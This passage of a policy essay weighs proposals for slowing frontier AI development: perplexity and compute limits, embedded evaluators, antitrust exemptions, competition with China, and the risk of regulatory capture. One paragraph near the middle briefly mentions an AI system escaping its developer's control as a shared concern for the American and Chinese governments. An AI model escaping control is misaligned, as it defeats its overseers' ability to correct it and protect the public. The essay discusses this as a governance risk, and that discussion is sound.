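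Companies might also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily make its model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. He would rather limit computing power. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to computing power as a guide, because much of the recent progress comes from using the same computers more efficiently. Both objections seem right, which is a reason to use several measures.

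### Who could check

In an assurance game, even a modest penalty can persuade firms to hold back, but only if someone can detect a breach. For a perplexity limit, an outside tester could run the test on the company's own machines while keeping the test text secret. The tester would also have to know that the model was the company's most advanced, so access to the company matters as much as the test.

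Embedded evaluators could provide that access. Anthropic promised in September to admit them and has begun working with some. OpenAI has made the same promise. But Mowshowitz writes in his essay on Amodei's proposals that the labs haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also suspects that an unwilling company could easily game required risk reports.

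Under Amodei's plan, the government could license testers and block a model even before the company used it internally. A block would be much harder to ignore than a bad report. It would also require officials who understand the tests well enough to defend blocking a product worth billions of dollars.

### Antitrust law and firms that stay outside

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products can look like one of these, whatever its purpose. The Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case in 1969. AI companies would say they want to delay dangerous products rather than safety equipment, but a court would have to check that claim.

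Congress could exempt agreements about safety limits from antitrust law, preferably only those that a federal agency supervises. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent. In 2020 the government used it to sponsor an agreement on pandemic medical supplies, which gave participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. A broad exemption would be riskier, because companies that discuss their training schedules could easily go on to discuss prices or customers.

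OpenAI's common limits would need antitrust protection most if companies adopted them privately. Amodei's law would largely avoid the problem, since a company that obeys a regulator's waiting period isn't conspiring with its rivals. Companies may also campaign together for a law without violating antitrust law.

Another weakness of a private agreement is that companies could refuse to join. Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers didn't sign the Accord. If an outsider catches up, the signatories will be under pressure to abandon their limits. A federal law could cover every company that sells its models in the United States, though it would be harder to apply to training abroad.

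### China and the president

Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A 90-day waiting period is about half of a six-month lead, but it wouldn't stop all work, because researchers could continue with their older models while they studied the new one.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions without falling behind if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills to tighten those restrictions. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

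Stein-Perlman raises a harder problem. If a company only limits the models it trains, its researchers will keep discovering better methods, which Chinese developers could steal and use immediately. That would probably end the slowdown. This risk is a strong argument for better security during any pause, and Anthropic gave better security as one of the reasons for its own pause.

Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, and he welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. China has less reason to agree to limits while the United States restricts its access to chips. But both governments have an interest in hearing about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, even if they agree on little else.

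The most immediate obstacle is Trump's vow in late September never to "stifle" AI, reported in the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). If he vetoed a law like Amodei's, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

His administration has not always acted in line with that vow. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the first customers for GPT-5.6. Trump might accept some powers to block models if supporters present those powers as national security measures. States could also act without him, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to set stricter rules in most areas.

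### Whether the leaders want rules that suit them

Dave Karpf objects that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who fears that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

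Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and its associates are so closely tied to AI safety organisations that outside auditors wouldn't really be independent. The article is partisan, but the concern about independence is reasonable. A law could require auditors to disclose their funding and bar them from assessing companies they have financial ties to. Regulators, rather than companies, could also choose the auditors.

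Suspicion of self-interest is a stronger objection to some proposals than to others. A leading company would benefit from a limit that stopped followers from catching up, but Amodei's plan would also let regulators block Anthropic's own next model. He also opposes letting companies use compliance as a defense against lawsuits. He had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his support for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator.

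Le Pogam's point applies most strongly to fixed costs. A company with revenue of $60 billion can easily absorb a $20 million audit, but the same audit might put a company with revenue of $40 million out of business. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would spare most start-ups, but not a small company that wanted to compete at the frontier. One answer would be to pay for that company's tests with public money. Karpf's objection is an argument for a public regulator, which is much closer to Amodei's legislation than to the Accord.

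### Limits on training, and what happens at release

Pachocki's perplexity limit would apply to training and wouldn't determine who gets a model or how long testers have with it. He also wants shared norms for testing very capable models by the time anyone first uses them. Altman and Brockman's proposal is similar at its core, but they also want common standards to reduce misuse by outsiders. Neither proposal would change much for a model that stays below the first threshold.

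Amodei's waiting period would also not restrict public releases, because it limits only a company's use of a new model in its own research. His testing rules would affect releases directly, since regulators could keep a dangerous model off the market. Stein-Perlman's second choice, after limits on computing power, is a mandatory delay before deployment.

The Accord might improve release decisions indirectly if auditors find that a company ignores its own rules. But an auditor who checks only those rules can't object when the company weakens them. A company could also stay within OpenAI's proposed limits and still give its testers less than a week.
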